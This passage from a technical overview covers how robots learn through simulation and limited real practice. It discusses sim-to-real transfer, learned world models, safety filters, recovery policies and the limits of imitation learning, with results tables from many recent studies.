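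Over several months, the policy gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience, roughly 140,000 times the 800 robot-hours behind *QT-Opt*'s grasping policy. Training ran on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. The team then gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. A full scramble took 26 face turns, about as many as any cube can need:

| Randomization | Sensing of the cube's faces | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
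|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% in the third row represents two successes in ten attempts. Even after all that training, the hand usually dropped the cube or got stuck before finishing.

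Randomization made the largest difference to vision. A network trained without it estimated the cube's orientation with an error of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomization, the error rose slightly in simulation, to 6.5 degrees, but fell to 7.8 degrees in reality.

A policy that transfers to a real robot once may not keep working. The team had earlier trained a policy to turn a block with the same type of hand, and it averaged 18.8 turns in a row. When they ran that policy again after modifying the hand, it averaged 4.0.

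### System identification

*System identification* measures the real robot and tunes the simulator to match. Engineers send the robot a series of commands and record how it moves. They then replay the commands in simulation and search for the settings that give the smallest total error:

Σ_t | s_t(real) − s_t(sim, ξ) |²

Here s_t is the robot's state at time t, and the sum runs over the whole recording. Kovalev and colleagues used this method on the walking robot whose simulated version kept falling over.

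The measurements take up robot time and wear out parts, and the violent movements that provide the most information about a motor can also damage it. Tuning also can't add physics that the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulator treats cardboard as rigid, changing the friction setting won't make it bend.

Engineers can partly fix such omissions by training a neural network on real recordings to correct the simulator's predictions. In 2019, researchers replaced the standard motor formula for a four-legged robot called ANYmal with such a network. According to He and Xu, policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on the real robot without further training, and could also help it stand up after a fall.

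### Dividing a budget of real measurements

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested whether it is better to measure a robot more carefully or to randomize the simulation more widely. They used a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance. A second simulated pendulum, with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, stood in for the real robot. The learner was not given these values and began by assuming that both were 1.0.

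The researchers varied the number of measuring runs, from 0 to 50, and the width of the randomization, from none to 50% either side of the estimated values. In each measuring run, the motor applied random forces while a noisy sensor recorded the pendulum's speed. They trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations and tested them on the hidden pendulum. Scores were negative, and higher scores were better.

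Without randomization, policies scored −771 on average with no measuring runs, about −420 after five, −344 after ten and −337 after fifty. Nearly all the benefit came from the first ten runs. The estimates of mass and length were still far from the true values after fifty runs, which suggests that the policies needed only a roughly correct simulator.

Once the learner had any measurements, randomizing made the policies worse, and the widest setting lowered their scores by 165 to 198 points. With no measurements, policies trained with randomization across every plausible mass and length, a range that included the true values, still scored only −749. Rizvi and Tomar think a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. Some of these policies may also have needed longer training, since they had more to learn.

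The study never used a physical robot, which is a more serious limitation than usual for its question because both pendulums followed the same equations and the learner only had to find two numbers. Real robots also have loose gears, delays and complicated friction, which may not fit the simulator's equations at all. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful in such cases, and say their result doesn't show that measurement is better there.

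The advice to measure first and randomize what remains uncertain fits some experience with real robots. In 2018, researchers found that randomizing the simulated physics was not enough to make a four-legged robot walk. They first had to improve the simulation of its motors, and then they randomized what was still uncertain.

### Online adaptation

*Online adaptation* lets a policy infer physical properties, such as how slippery a table is, from what happens as it acts. A robot that could do this would not need to push every glass cautiously.

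One well-known version is *rapid motor adaptation*, introduced for a four-legged robot in 2021. The policy first trains in simulation with access to the true settings, which a network compresses into a short code. A second network then learns to estimate that code from the robot's recent movements and commands. The true settings are unknown on the real robot, so the policy uses the estimate. The robot adapted to new conditions within a fraction of a second.

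The Rubik's Cube policy learned to adapt without a separate network because it had a memory and had practised in many simulators. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the cube over. Flips eventually took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they disabled a random finger joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

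A robot that adapts online has to act before it knows how to act safely. In the simulated trials, the policy was most likely to fail during the first few flips. The real hand also seemed to drop the cube more often early on, although the team did not count the drops. Drops are acceptable with a plastic cube, but a robot that learns a glass is slippery by dropping it will probably have broken the glass.

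### Mixing simulated and real data

*Co-training* uses simulated and real data together. In imitation learning, for example, the training program can minimize

L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

where L_real and L_sim measure how badly the policy reproduces the real and simulated examples, and α is the weight on the real ones. The weight matters because simulated data is so plentiful. If a program drew examples evenly from 50 real demonstrations and 80,000 simulated ones, only about one in 1,600 would be real.

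Someone still has to collect the real data, and a poor mixture can make the policy worse. He and Xu warn that changing the proportions in the mixture can greatly change a robot's success rate, and that a network may learn to recognise an example's source instead of learning the task.

Simulation can greatly reduce the amount of real data a robot needs. In 2018, a grasping system that combined real pictures with simulated ones altered to look real needed up to 50 times less real data for the same performance. A 2019 system succeeded in 70% of real grasps after training only in simulation, and in 91% after further training on 5,000 real grasps. He and Xu consider this comparable to *QT-Opt*, which used 580,000 real grasps. Simulation therefore replaced about 99% of the real attempts at picking objects out of a bin, which is strong evidence that the demands of physical practice had been holding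 this skill back.

### Walking, drone racing and assembly

Walking robots have benefited most from simulation. Around 2021, the simulator Isaac Gym ran the physics and the learning on the same graphics processor, which made training 100 to 1,000 times faster. By 2022, researchers could train thousands of simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal at once, teaching it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The policies also worked on the real robot. In 2023, a drone beat human world champions at racing, using a policy trained in simulation with corrections learned from real flights.

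Handling objects took longer. Aljalbout and colleagues point to contact, which simulators approximate crudely even though it largely determines whether a robot can grip or assemble something. A racing drone touches nothing, so most of its errors come from its motors and the air, and engineers can measure both. A walking robot touches the ground with its feet, which are few and which its designers know well. It can often rely on joint sensors instead of cameras, and it can correct a slightly bad step with the next one. A robot hand has to handle objects that nobody has measured, often with millimetre accuracy, and it may not be able to recover from a slip.

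Handling objects is also harder to learn by trial and error, even in a perfect simulator. A robot that moves at random may sometimes stumble forward, but it will almost never pick up a table leg and screw it into a hole. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with OmniReset, a method that uses the simulator's ability to start an attempt from any arrangement of objects.

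OmniReset starts some attempts with the object on the table and the arm elsewhere. In others, the gripper is already beside the object, holding it in mid-air, or touching it when it is almost in place. The policy first learns to finish the task from the easy positions, where it sometimes succeeds by luck. It can then learn to reach those positions from further away. No person demonstrates the task or decides the order of training. On a real robot, someone would have to put a peg partway into a hole, close the gripper around it, and repeat this many thousands of times.

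The researchers trained policies that knew every object's exact position, then used 80,000 simulated demonstrations from them to train new policies that relied on cameras. To help the transfer, they measured the real arm's friction, inertia and delays and randomized around those values. These were the success rates:

| | Inserting a peg | Screwing in a table leg | Inserting a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
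| Simulation, exact positions | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Simulation, cameras | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Real robot, cameras | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Real robot, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |

Policies that copied 100 real demonstrations succeeded only about 2% of the time. The simulated success rates predicted the real ones poorly. The camera policy that did best in simulation did worst in reality, and the other two did better on the real robot.

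The peg result also depended on retries. The robot often dropped the peg and picked it up again before getting it in, so the 85% success rate includes many attempts that would have failed with a breakable object.

### Reasoning models that practise in simulation

In November 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained a general-purpose language model to control a robot (*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*). They used Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In each round, the model receives the camera images, reasons about what to do and chooses the gripper's next position. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there and stops it before the next round begins.

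The training closely resembled that of the coding agent described earlier. The model made groups of eight attempts at each simulated task, and the researchers discarded groups in which every attempt had the same result. The untrained model almost never succeeded at most tasks, so the researchers began with those where it succeeded about 2% of the time and added harder ones as it improved.

The model first trained on LIBERO, a collection of tasks for a simulated one-armed robot, where its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. It then trained on picking up objects and lining up blocks with a simulated two-armed robot. The whole process used about 348,000 attempts, not counting the discarded groups. If each attempt took two minutes, a single real robot running continuously would have needed about 16 months.

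The researchers then tested the model on a real two-armed robot that it had never practised with. Ten trials involved pushing three blocks into a row with a set square, and twenty involved lifting everyday objects. The fully trained model succeeded in 18 of the 30 trials, the version trained only on LIBERO in 7, and the untrained model in none. These were the causes of failure:

| Cause | Untrained | LIBERO only | Fully trained |
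|---|---|---|---|
| Used up its 25 rounds | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| Knocked the object over | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Left the blocks out of line | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reasoned for too long in one round | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stopped in an unsafe position | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Did not lift the object fully | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Picked up the wrong object | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Let the ball roll away | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 30 | 23 | 12 |

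Half of the fully trained model's failures happened because it ran out of rounds, which wastes time but doesn't necessarily damage anything. Each of the three models knocked over an air pump in both of its trials, and none could pick up a brush.

The result is impressive for a model with no practice on real robots, but with only 30 trials, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The fully trained model had also practised simulated versions of both test tasks, which probably explains much of its lead over the LIBERO version. On the full set of RoboDojo tasks, which are simulated, it succeeded in only 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised.

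Stopping after each movement probably made the transfer easier, because the robot didn't have to predict fast motion accurately. Stopping also makes the robot slow. Even on very fast hardware, the model would take about 4.3 seconds to reason through each round, so the robot could not catch a falling glass.

### Practising in a learned world model

A *learned world model*, like the neural-network simulator that Singh studied, learns from recorded data to predict the results of a robot's actions. Many of these models generate video. They can learn how a towel folds from recordings of towels, so nobody has to write equations for the folding.

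*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a policy inside a world model. The world model starts from a recorded camera image. The policy chooses a short series of movements, and the world model generates a video clip of the result. The last frame of the clip becomes the policy's next observation, and the cycle repeats until the simulated attempt ends. Another network then assesses from the video whether the task succeeded. The training program compares several simulated attempts from the same starting image and adjusts the policy, much as it would for a coding agent.

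Errors accumulate because each clip starts from the end of the previous one. If each clip has a 95% chance of showing the right outcome and the errors are independent, all ten clips in an attempt will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A small mistake can also change everything after it. If the video shows an object jumping into the gripper before the fingers touch it, the later clips will continue as if the robot had grasped it.

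World models also tend to be too optimistic. Like the walking data in Singh's study, demonstrations contain few failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models often showed a task being completed after the robot had failed to grip the object. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two world models made tasks look easier than they were on a real robot, although the comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task.

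To reduce these errors, Liu and colleagues added recordings of failures and trained the world model on sequences of its own predictions. They also trained a network to distinguish whole predicted sequences from real recordings of the same actions, and adjusted the world model to make the two harder to tell apart. Errors in the predicted positions of objects fell by 39%. On four real tasks, practice in this model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points over the starting policy, compared with about 8 points for practice in the uncorrected model.

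A world model can also show the arm moving correctly while the object responds as it would to a different action. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a model built for training robot policies. The model's scores for possible actions were almost unrelated to the results of those actions in a physics simulator.

To correct this, the researchers used an ordinary simulator to try five different actions from exactly the same starting point, and trained the world model on the differences. This relied on being able to reset the simulator at will, so such data would be hard to collect on a real robot.

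They then trained policies in the original and corrected world models and tested each policy 50 times in each of four real scenes. The overall success rate was 46.0% with the original model and 76.5% with the corrected one. In a two-step task with a cup and a banana, it rose from 14% to 62%. This comparison is among the strongest evidence from real robots in 2026, because both policies faced the same arrangements of objects and the operator didn't know which one was running. It shows that a better world model produces a better policy, but it doesn't show how either policy compares with one trained by the same amount of practice on a real robot.

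Two other papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, practice with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* reports that a world model trained to follow the robot's actions more closely led to success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than a rival model, with 25 trials per result.

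World models can also help a robot learn more from a small amount of real practice. *WorldSample* (2026) added simulated experience to each real attempt while a robot was learning. The robot's average success rate across five tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for an established method that learned from real practice without a world model. On two of the tasks, the robot reached 95% with a third to a half fewer real movements. On the hardest task, the success rate rose from 10% to 42%.

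## Limiting what a robot may try while it learns

Even after practising in simulation, a robot usually needs some practice in the real world, where it may break a glass, a motor or a finger. *Safe exploration* means learning by trial and error while keeping harmful attempts rare or impossible. A robot learning by trial and error normally discovers a danger by having an accident. To prevent the accident, engineers have to supply knowledge of the danger in another way, such as through equations, a simulator, demonstrations or recordings of earlier failures.

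In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues made this one of the field's standard problems. They asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. In their main example, a cleaning robot looks for faster ways to mop but must not try putting the mop into an electrical outlet. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats this example.

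Engineers could often write such rules by hand. A robot helicopter, for example, can be programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues argued that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They suggested alternatives, including demonstrations, simulation, free exploration inside a region where the robot can recover from even the worst action, and a trusted policy that can take over. Most methods in use in 2026 develop one of these ideas.

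*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed building simple test environments with avoidable catastrophes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided a set of small simulated worlds for several safety problems, and defined safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. Since then, it has been hard to combine safety guarantees with useful skills. According to Wendl, As and colleagues in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), methods with mathematical guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, and methods that can handle such tasks typically fail to keep the robot safe as it learns.

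### A limit on the average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives the robot two separate scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing harm. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the average reward per attempt, J_c is the average cost per attempt, and d is the limit the engineer sets on J_c. If each spill has a cost of 1, setting d to 0.05 allows an average of five spills per hundred attempts.

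One common solution uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ (lambda), which works like a price on harm:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The training program adjusts the policy to raise L, then updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

η (eta) sets how fast the penalty changes. Suppose the pouring arm earns 1 for a full glass, the limit on spills is 5% of attempts, and the arm currently spills in 25%. If η is 10, the penalty rises from 0 to 2, so each spill cancels the reward from two full glasses. Once spills drop below 5%, the penalty starts to fall.

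The penalty for spilling rises only after the arm has spilled too often, so with this method the arm can exceed its spill limit early in training. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods of this type guarantee safety only once training has converged, and even then the guarantee is only probabilistic.

As with the $50,000 instrument, a low average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a light knock costs 1, destroying an instrument costs 1,000, and the limit d is 0.1. One policy lightly knocks something once in every ten attempts and does nothing worse. Another destroys the instrument once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise hits nothing. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per attempt, so both meet the limit.

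An engineer could raise the penalty for destroying the instrument to a million, which would allow it only once in ten million attempts, but no robot could make enough attempts to check this. The engineer could instead give each hazard its own limit, as the formulation in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) allows. The robot then can't make up for more disasters with fewer knocks, but each limit still applies to an average.

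Training may not keep even the average number of falls within the limit. *SafeExplorer* tested two constrained methods on three simulated robots, with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. Both methods met the limit on the easiest robot, but on the other two their falls reached up to 19 times the limit. With one method, a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 ended up falling on nearly every attempt, with an average of 0.96 falls per attempt.

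### Filters that replace a dangerous action

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes the action if it is dangerous. Unlike a limit on the average, it applies at every step.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative after a failure. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

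h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now)

where α (alpha) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Let h be the distance between a gripper and a glass. If the gripper is 10 centimetres away and α is 0.2, it may close to 8 centimetres in the next step, then to 6.4, then to 5.12. After ten steps it can be no closer than about 1.1 centimetres.

The gripper never hits the glass, because after k steps

h(k) ≥ (1 − α)^k h(0) ≥ 0

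*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses this argument to show that a system that starts safe and obeys the rule at every step stays safe. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a smaller α keeps the robot further from the edge. With α at 0.05, the gripper's first step could bring it no closer than 9.5 centimetres to the glass, while an α of 1 would let it reach the glass in one step.

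The filter also tries to interfere as little as possible. In *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025), it picks the allowed action closest to the original one:

minimize ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now)

If the policy's action would move the gripper 1 centimetre towards the glass, the filter does not change it. If the action would move the gripper 5 centimetres, the filter reduces the movement to 2. A robot that has to pick up the glass needs a different h, perhaps one that limits its speed or force at contact.

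Distance alone is not enough for a heavy arm, which can't stop at once. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs

0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 metres

or 6.25 centimetres to stop. At a distance of 5 centimetres it has not touched the glass, but no action can prevent the collision. A valid barrier function has to account for speed so that the robot always has a safe action left. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the difficulty of constructing a valid function as a well-known drawback of the approach.

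*Reachability analysis* works out where failure is still avoidable. Let ℓ(s) be the robot's safety margin in state s, such as its distance from the glass. The analysis finds a value V that satisfies

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) )

V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always chooses the safest action. For the moving arm, V is 3.75 centimetres at a distance of 10 centimetres and negative at a distance of 5 centimetres. The simplest reachability filter does not change the policy's actions until V is close to zero, then takes full control.

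*Safety with Agency* (2025) contrasts this abrupt override with the smoother corrections of a barrier function. But a barrier function generally keeps the robot inside a region smaller than the largest safe one. Exact reachability calculations become impractical when there are many joints and objects to track, so researchers often use neural networks to approximate V.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. The robot's walking policy had already finished training, so the experiment did not test safe learning. Without the filter, the robot broke its limits 10.04 times per second, mostly by demanding too much torque from its motors. With the filter, the rate fell to 0.80 per second, and all the remaining violations were of the joints' speed limits.

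In simulation, the same filter removed every violation. The difference came from errors in the filter's model of the robot. The manufacturer's description of the humanoid misstated its weight by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the total, and the researchers could only partly correct the error. Muraccioli and colleagues show mathematically that model errors let the robot stray outside the safe region, and that larger errors let it stray farther. Their guarantee also requires at least one action that satisfies all the limits, but on simulated rough ground the limits sometimes conflicted and no action satisfied them all.

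### Hazards outside the model

A filter's guarantee covers only the hazards that engineers have described. Muraccioli and colleagues commanded a simulated humanoid to walk very fast. Without the filter, every attempt ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or collided with itself. The filter prevented all of these violations, but it had no rules about falling, and every attempt ended in a fall instead. The robot typically lasted about half a second longer with the filter than without it.

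Engineers can train a filter to recognize hazards that are hard to describe in equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learned to stop a real robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. The researchers trained a world model on 1,300 recordings and ran the reachability analysis inside it. Most recordings showed random movements, but 150 demonstrated spilling the sweets, so a filter built on a world model also needs examples of failure.

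A safety filter also needs the right sensors. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before it overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

A robot can guard against unknown hazards by treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) builds this caution into learned filters. This caution can catch dangers that nobody thought to list, but it may also keep the robot away from harmless new situations that it needs to explore. It would not necessarily help with the pan, since wax about to burn may look ordinary to a camera that can't detect heat.

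Learning creates a further problem because it changes the robot's behaviour after engineers have tuned the filter. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set a margin for prediction errors using data from one policy, then tested it on policies trained later. The margin covered between 0.3% and 95% of cases, depending on the policy. An earlier version of the paper reported no violations on a simulated balancing task, but the corrected tests found violations on about 14% of steps. Engineers can retune the margin as the policy changes, but this requires new measurements each time.

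### Recovery policies

A *recovery policy* is a second policy that takes over when the robot is near danger, moves it somewhere safer and then hands back control. For the pouring arm, it might turn the jug upright. Three projects from 2026 tested recovery policies during learning, two of them on real robots.

In Failure-Aware RL, published in January, Li and colleagues record three kinds of demonstration: successful attempts, escapes from near-accidents and actual failures. A world model trained on the successes and failures predicts whether the robot's next few movements will end badly. When the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy trained on the escapes chooses the movement instead of the main policy. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the main policy practises.

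To test the method, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks. The robot must push a puck without losing it over the edge of the workspace, knock a ball into a goal without letting it roll away, push a fragile object past a wall, and push another object around a vase. During a million steps of practice, the method reduced failed attempts by 43.6% on average compared with the same training without protection. Looking several steps ahead helped most with the rolling ball, where the robot failed in 879 attempts, compared with 1,687 when a simpler network estimated the risk directly.

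Li and colleagues also tried three constrained methods on the same partly trained policy. On the puck task, these methods ended with average scores between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL. The researchers suspect that the constrained methods push a policy away from the skills it learned from demonstrations.

They then counted failures on a real Franka arm, with 50 practice attempts at each of three tasks. Failures fell by 73.1% on average, although the team counted failing steps, so one bad attempt could count more than once. The arm's average score also rose.

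However, this count leaves out the failures that the team staged beforehand. For each task, a person spent 10 to 20 minutes steering the arm into failures, which may have caused as many accidents as the method later prevented in 50 attempts. Staged accidents are easier to manage, because a person can work slowly, use cheap objects and stop before anything important breaks. The recordings could also prevent many more failures in a longer training run.

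SafeExplorer, published in July, uses a recovery policy that takes over when a walking robot tilts too far or its body leaves a safe range of heights. These limits start tight and loosen during training, so the main policy gradually has to handle harder situations itself. The paper counted failures only in simulation.

Sharing control can confuse learning, because the training program may credit or blame the main policy for movements that the recovery policy made. SafeExplorer adjusts the main policy only for its own choices. Separately, it teaches the main policy to copy the recovery policy's movements, but only from recoveries that succeeded. These were the average numbers of falls during training:

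| | HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Ant (four-legged) | Unitree Go1 (four-legged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Constrained method (CPO) | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| Constrained method (PPO-Lagrangian) | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction from ordinary learning | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction, counting the recovery policy's own training | 21 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

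The last row is the fairer measure for someone starting from nothing, because the robot also fell while learning the recovery policy. Engineers could train this policy in simulation or use a hand-designed controller instead. They could also reuse one recovery policy for many tasks, which would bring the benefit closer to the larger figures. Even so, 830 falls would be a lot for a real Go1.

The Ant results show how much SafeExplorer depends on the quality of its recovery policy. In a test of one trained Ant, recoveries from the situations it got into succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, compared with 97% or more for the other two robots. SafeExplorer still learned to walk well on the Ant, mainly because it ignored failed recoveries when choosing what to copy. On a fourth simulated robot, the recovery policies were so poor that they caused about three times as many falls as ordinary learning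 and ruined the training. The researchers recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) counted unsafe events on a real Franka arm as it learned to pick up a USB connector and plug it in without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas of a computer's circuit board. A neural network estimated the risk of each movement and how uncertain that estimate was. A recovery policy took over if either was too high, so the robot also backed away from situations that the network had little data about.

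Each method had three separate training sessions of three hours:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery, using a standard risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

This is the strongest of the three results, because it covers 27 hours of real practice with the first, second and fourth methods alone and counts accidents throughout. Comparing the last two rows also isolates the benefit of considering uncertainty. But the arm still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, which would be far too often if each one destroyed the circuit board.

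The risk predictor also became less reliable when the surroundings changed. It detected 82% of unsafe attempts with familiar objects and cables, but only 57% with unfamiliar objects on the table and the cables rearranged. Shithil and Liu say their method can't guarantee zero violations. The method also needed 200 recorded recoveries for the USB task, as well as examples of failures, which were used to train the predictor and set its thresholds.

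### Stopping an attempt early

A robot without a recovery policy can stop when an attempt is going badly. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a network to estimate the chance of success throughout an attempt, then stops the robot if the estimate falls too low. Stopping early can prevent damage and save time.

The threshold has to separate real trouble from ordinary variation. Many systems set it with *conformal prediction*, which compares new attempts with earlier successful ones. In a simple version, an engineer records the highest failure score from each of 99 successful attempts and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest. The next successful attempt of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

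Setting a failure detector's threshold requires only examples of success, which partly answers the objection that failure predictors need examples of failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its thresholds this way and tests them on tasks that its detector was not trained on. The method limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about how many failures the detector will miss. The false-alarm rate can also change as the robot learns, since a new policy may succeed in a way that looks unusual.

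Different warning signs can complement each other. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors for vision-language-action models and raises an alarm if either one does. One is good at catching erratic and sometimes dangerous movement, and the other can warn before movement becomes erratic. On six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per policy, the combination performed more consistently across tasks than either detector alone.

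Knowing what kind of failure is coming would help a robot choose a response, but the kind of failure is much harder to identify on new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a system identified the type of failure on a real robot with 54% to 57% accuracy on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy was 13% to 22%, roughly the same as random guessing.

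As with hot equipment and volatile chemicals, stopping a robot is not always safe. If an arm freezes while holding a tilted jug, the liquid keeps pouring. A gripper that stops in mid-air can hold a glass securely, but one that opens when it loses power will drop it. Engineers need to choose a safe response for each task, which sometimes means keeping the robot moving.

### When caution slows learning

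Protection can speed up learning if it prevents wasted attempts. After 175 minutes of practice in one session, SEVI's arm succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the standard recovery method.

Liu's system for learning from one demonstration had a similar benefit. It guides a real robot arm back when it strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, and backs the arm up when it gets stuck. After eight minutes of training, the arm inserted a USB connector in all 50 test attempts. A method without this guidance succeeded in 20 out of 50, though it started with 20 demonstrations. Liu did not count unsafe events, so the result is evidence about learning speed, not safety.

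The same guidance could prevent the arm from finding a better path than the demonstrated one, so Liu's system switches the guidance off permanently once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections. Switching it off is reasonable when the remaining mistakes are harmless, but riskier for a robot that handles glass or works near people.

Strict limits on every step can also cause unnecessary delays. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes applying limits only in the directions that need them. For example, a gripper close to a glass needs a limit on moving towards it but can safely move away at full speed.

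A harder problem arises when the best solution looks dangerous at first. Suppose a robot car could take a shortcut between two obstacles, but its model is too uncertain to predict whether the car will fit. A rule based on the worst plausible case forbids the shortcut, so the car never gets the data that would show the shortcut is safe.

Wendl and colleagues address this with a method called SOOPER. The robot begins with a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or earlier recordings. At each step, the new policy may act only if

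cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < d

The estimate assumes that the cautious policy will take over after this action, and it adds a penalty where the robot's model is uncertain. If the total would reach d, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The robot also gets extra reward for visiting these uncertain places, if it can stay within the limit. As it collects data there, the penalty shrinks and more actions become available, perhaps including the short cut.

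In a test of SOOPER, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, the car kept its average safety penalty within the set limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to outperform a safe starting policy without first going through a dangerous phase.

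The mathematical guarantee still depends on two demanding assumptions, that the starting policy is safe and that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are correct. The limit applies only to the average cost of an attempt. The method also relies on resets between attempts, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without them as an unsolved problem.

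## Learning from real attempts with human help

A robot that starts with a fairly good policy fails less often while it practises. The methods that now need only a few hundred real attempts therefore start from demonstrations, keep the robot's behaviour close to what already works, and usually let a person take over when an attempt goes wrong.

### Why copying alone stalls

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, says in its post *π∗0.6* (2025) that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that making it succeed every time is very hard. The company attributes this to compounding errors, like those of the pouring arm that tilted its jug slightly too far.

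*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a bound on the damage. Suppose a task has H steps and the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε at each one. If each step is worth at most one point, the policy's loss compared with the demonstrator is at most about

min(H, εH²)

The H² appears because a robot can make a mistake at any of the H steps, and if it can't recover, it fails at all the steps that follow.

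A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 300 steps during a 30-second pour. If its policy errs once in 1,000 decisions and each error spoils only one step, it would lose an average of 0.3 steps per attempt. If it never recovered from an error, it would lose about 41 steps on average, and in a pour twice as long it would lose about 149, more than three times as many.

Errors from pure copying may grow faster for robots than for language models. A language model chooses from a fixed set of tokens (words or parts of words), and for choices like these the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, as in the bound above. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous movements the error can grow exponentially, even in control problems that look easy. If each step increased the error by 2%, a gripper that started 1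 millimetre off would be about 7 millimetres off after 100 steps and 52 after 200.

The same paper shows that copying can avoid this growth if the demonstrations are varied enough, but that variety takes many demonstrations. Telrandhe and Sharma first trained their small arm on 51 demonstrations spread over a wide area, and it placed the cube in 8 of 20 trials. With 43 demonstrations packed into a smaller area, it succeeded in all 10 trials there.

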